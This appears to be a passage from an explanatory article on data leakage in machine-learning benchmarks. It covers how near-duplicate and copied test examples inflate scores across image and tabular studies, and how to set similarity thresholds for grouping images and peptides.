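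They report that no test image has a group mate in training. But this is true of any split that keeps groups whole, so it doesn't show whether the grouping separated similar images. For example, one copy of a photograph could be six bits from a centre and another copy seven bits away, and the two could then go into different groups.

To measure the effect of leakage, the researchers kept the test set fixed and added 10,955 near-copies of test images to the training set, after which 37% of test images had a near-copy in training. A vision-language model had labelled the training images, and people had labelled the test images. Accuracy against the human labels rose by less than 0.1 percentage points from 64.3%. On the 3,588 test images with near-copies, it rose from 67.3% to 67.6%, which is within the margin of error.

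When the researchers scored the same predictions against the vision-language model's labels for the test images, accuracy rose by 3.0 points. That model tends to label copies of an image the same way, even when it is wrong. A classifier that memorises a wrong label in training is therefore marked correct for repeating it in the test, but would be marked wrong against human labels.

This doesn't prove that near-copies are harmless whenever people label the test set. If people had also labelled the training images, memorising a copy would have given the right answer more often. Under a random split, 75% of images would have had another image from their group in the training set, about twice the share in this experiment.

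### Duplicates in 2,047 datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of duplicates on a much larger scale, using 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Roth copied 5%, 10% or 30% of the test rows into the training set and compared the resulting AUC with that of ordinary cross-validation. The table gives the average rise in AUC divided by the standard deviation of the rise across datasets, so a higher number means a more consistent effect.

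| Model | 5% copied | 10% copied | 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The effect was strongest in models that can memorise individual rows. A copied test row becomes its own nearest neighbour, and a decision tree with no limit on its depth can give every row its own branch. Random forests reduce this memorisation by averaging many trees, and XGBoost limits tree depth by default. The differences between models also grew with the number of copies. The average AUC of decision trees rose by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression when 5% of test rows were copied, and by 0.064 more when 30% were.

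A model's capacity to memorise is different from its predictive power. Gupta's transformer has 67 million parameters but lost less accuracy than nearest neighbour, and in Roth's study XGBoost gained less from copies than a single decision tree. Among the EEG decoders, however, the more accurate ones had a larger bias.

A model's capacity to memorise training rows also depends on how many features the data has relative to rows. Logistic regression could memorise the training rows in Kirin's preference probe, but the median dataset in Roth's study had about 1,900 rows and only 18 features, which is too few features to fit each row separately.

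Roth tested grouping on only one dataset, which records whether people clicked on advertisements. Splitting it at random gave an AUC 0.01 higher than keeping all rows for the same advertisement together. Most public datasets are uploaded without their ID columns, so Roth couldn't repeat this test on many others.

Roth compared random splits with splits by time, using training sets of the same size. In 14 datasets with real timestamps, the random split raised AUC by an average of 0.023, though the effect was positive in only 57% of them. The average change was 0.002 in 23 datasets where a column's name only suggested time, such as hours worked per week, and −0.006 in 92 datasets of currency prices, which Roth expected to contain no exploitable pattern over time. Changing the split made little difference when there was no structure to exploit, as in Shulman's simulation with no recording effect.

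We can't estimate from these results how much duplicates inflate published scores. Roth added exact copies at chosen rates, whereas real datasets contain unknown numbers of exact and approximate copies. Roth's baseline also used random folds, so any hidden groups or natural duplicates had already raised the baseline score.

### Choosing a threshold

A tight similarity threshold links only near-identical examples, so related ones may end up on opposite sides of the split. Loosening it catches more of them but can also link examples that merely look alike, creating huge groups or a test set unlike the data the model will be used on.

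*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses a high similarity threshold for identical images and a lower one for near-identical images, and counts the two separately.

A loose threshold can flag medical scans of different patients as copies. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, a common setting for perceptual hashes flagged 93% of the test images in a set of chest X-rays as copies of training images. The scans all show the same body part in nearly the same position, so their hashes are similar even when the patients differ. Comparing pixels directly worked better. In a set of brain scans, this method flagged 460 test images at a correlation threshold of 0.98 and 432 at 0.995, and the small drop suggests that most of the flagged images were real copies.

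Another check is to examine the pairs that narrowly miss the threshold. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) did this with product photographs collected from the web. Under a random split by filename, 60.5% of test images had a pixel-identical copy in training. Linking hashes within two bits gave a largest group of 131 images, the same as for exact copies. A six-bit limit raised it to 617. The study used the two-bit limit, then checked the extra pairs that a four-bit limit would have linked and found 49 near-identical pairs across the split, affecting at most 0.9% of test images.

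Related proteins have no clear boundary between copies and non-copies, so the threshold for grouping them has to depend on the intended use. The choice of which groups go into the test set also matters. *AutoPeptideML* (Fernández-Díaz, Cossio-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) fills the test set with the smallest groups first, which makes it as different from the training data as possible. That suits a search for unusual peptides, but it may underestimate accuracy for a laboratory that mostly studies variants of known peptides.

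*QMAP* (Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain, 2026), a benchmark for peptide models, recommends choosing the threshold using a sample of the peptides that people will want to test. The researcher measures how similar each one is to its closest match in the training data, then chooses the threshold that gives the test set about the same range of similarities. The sample needs no potency measurements, so a laboratory can choose the threshold before testing any of the new peptides.
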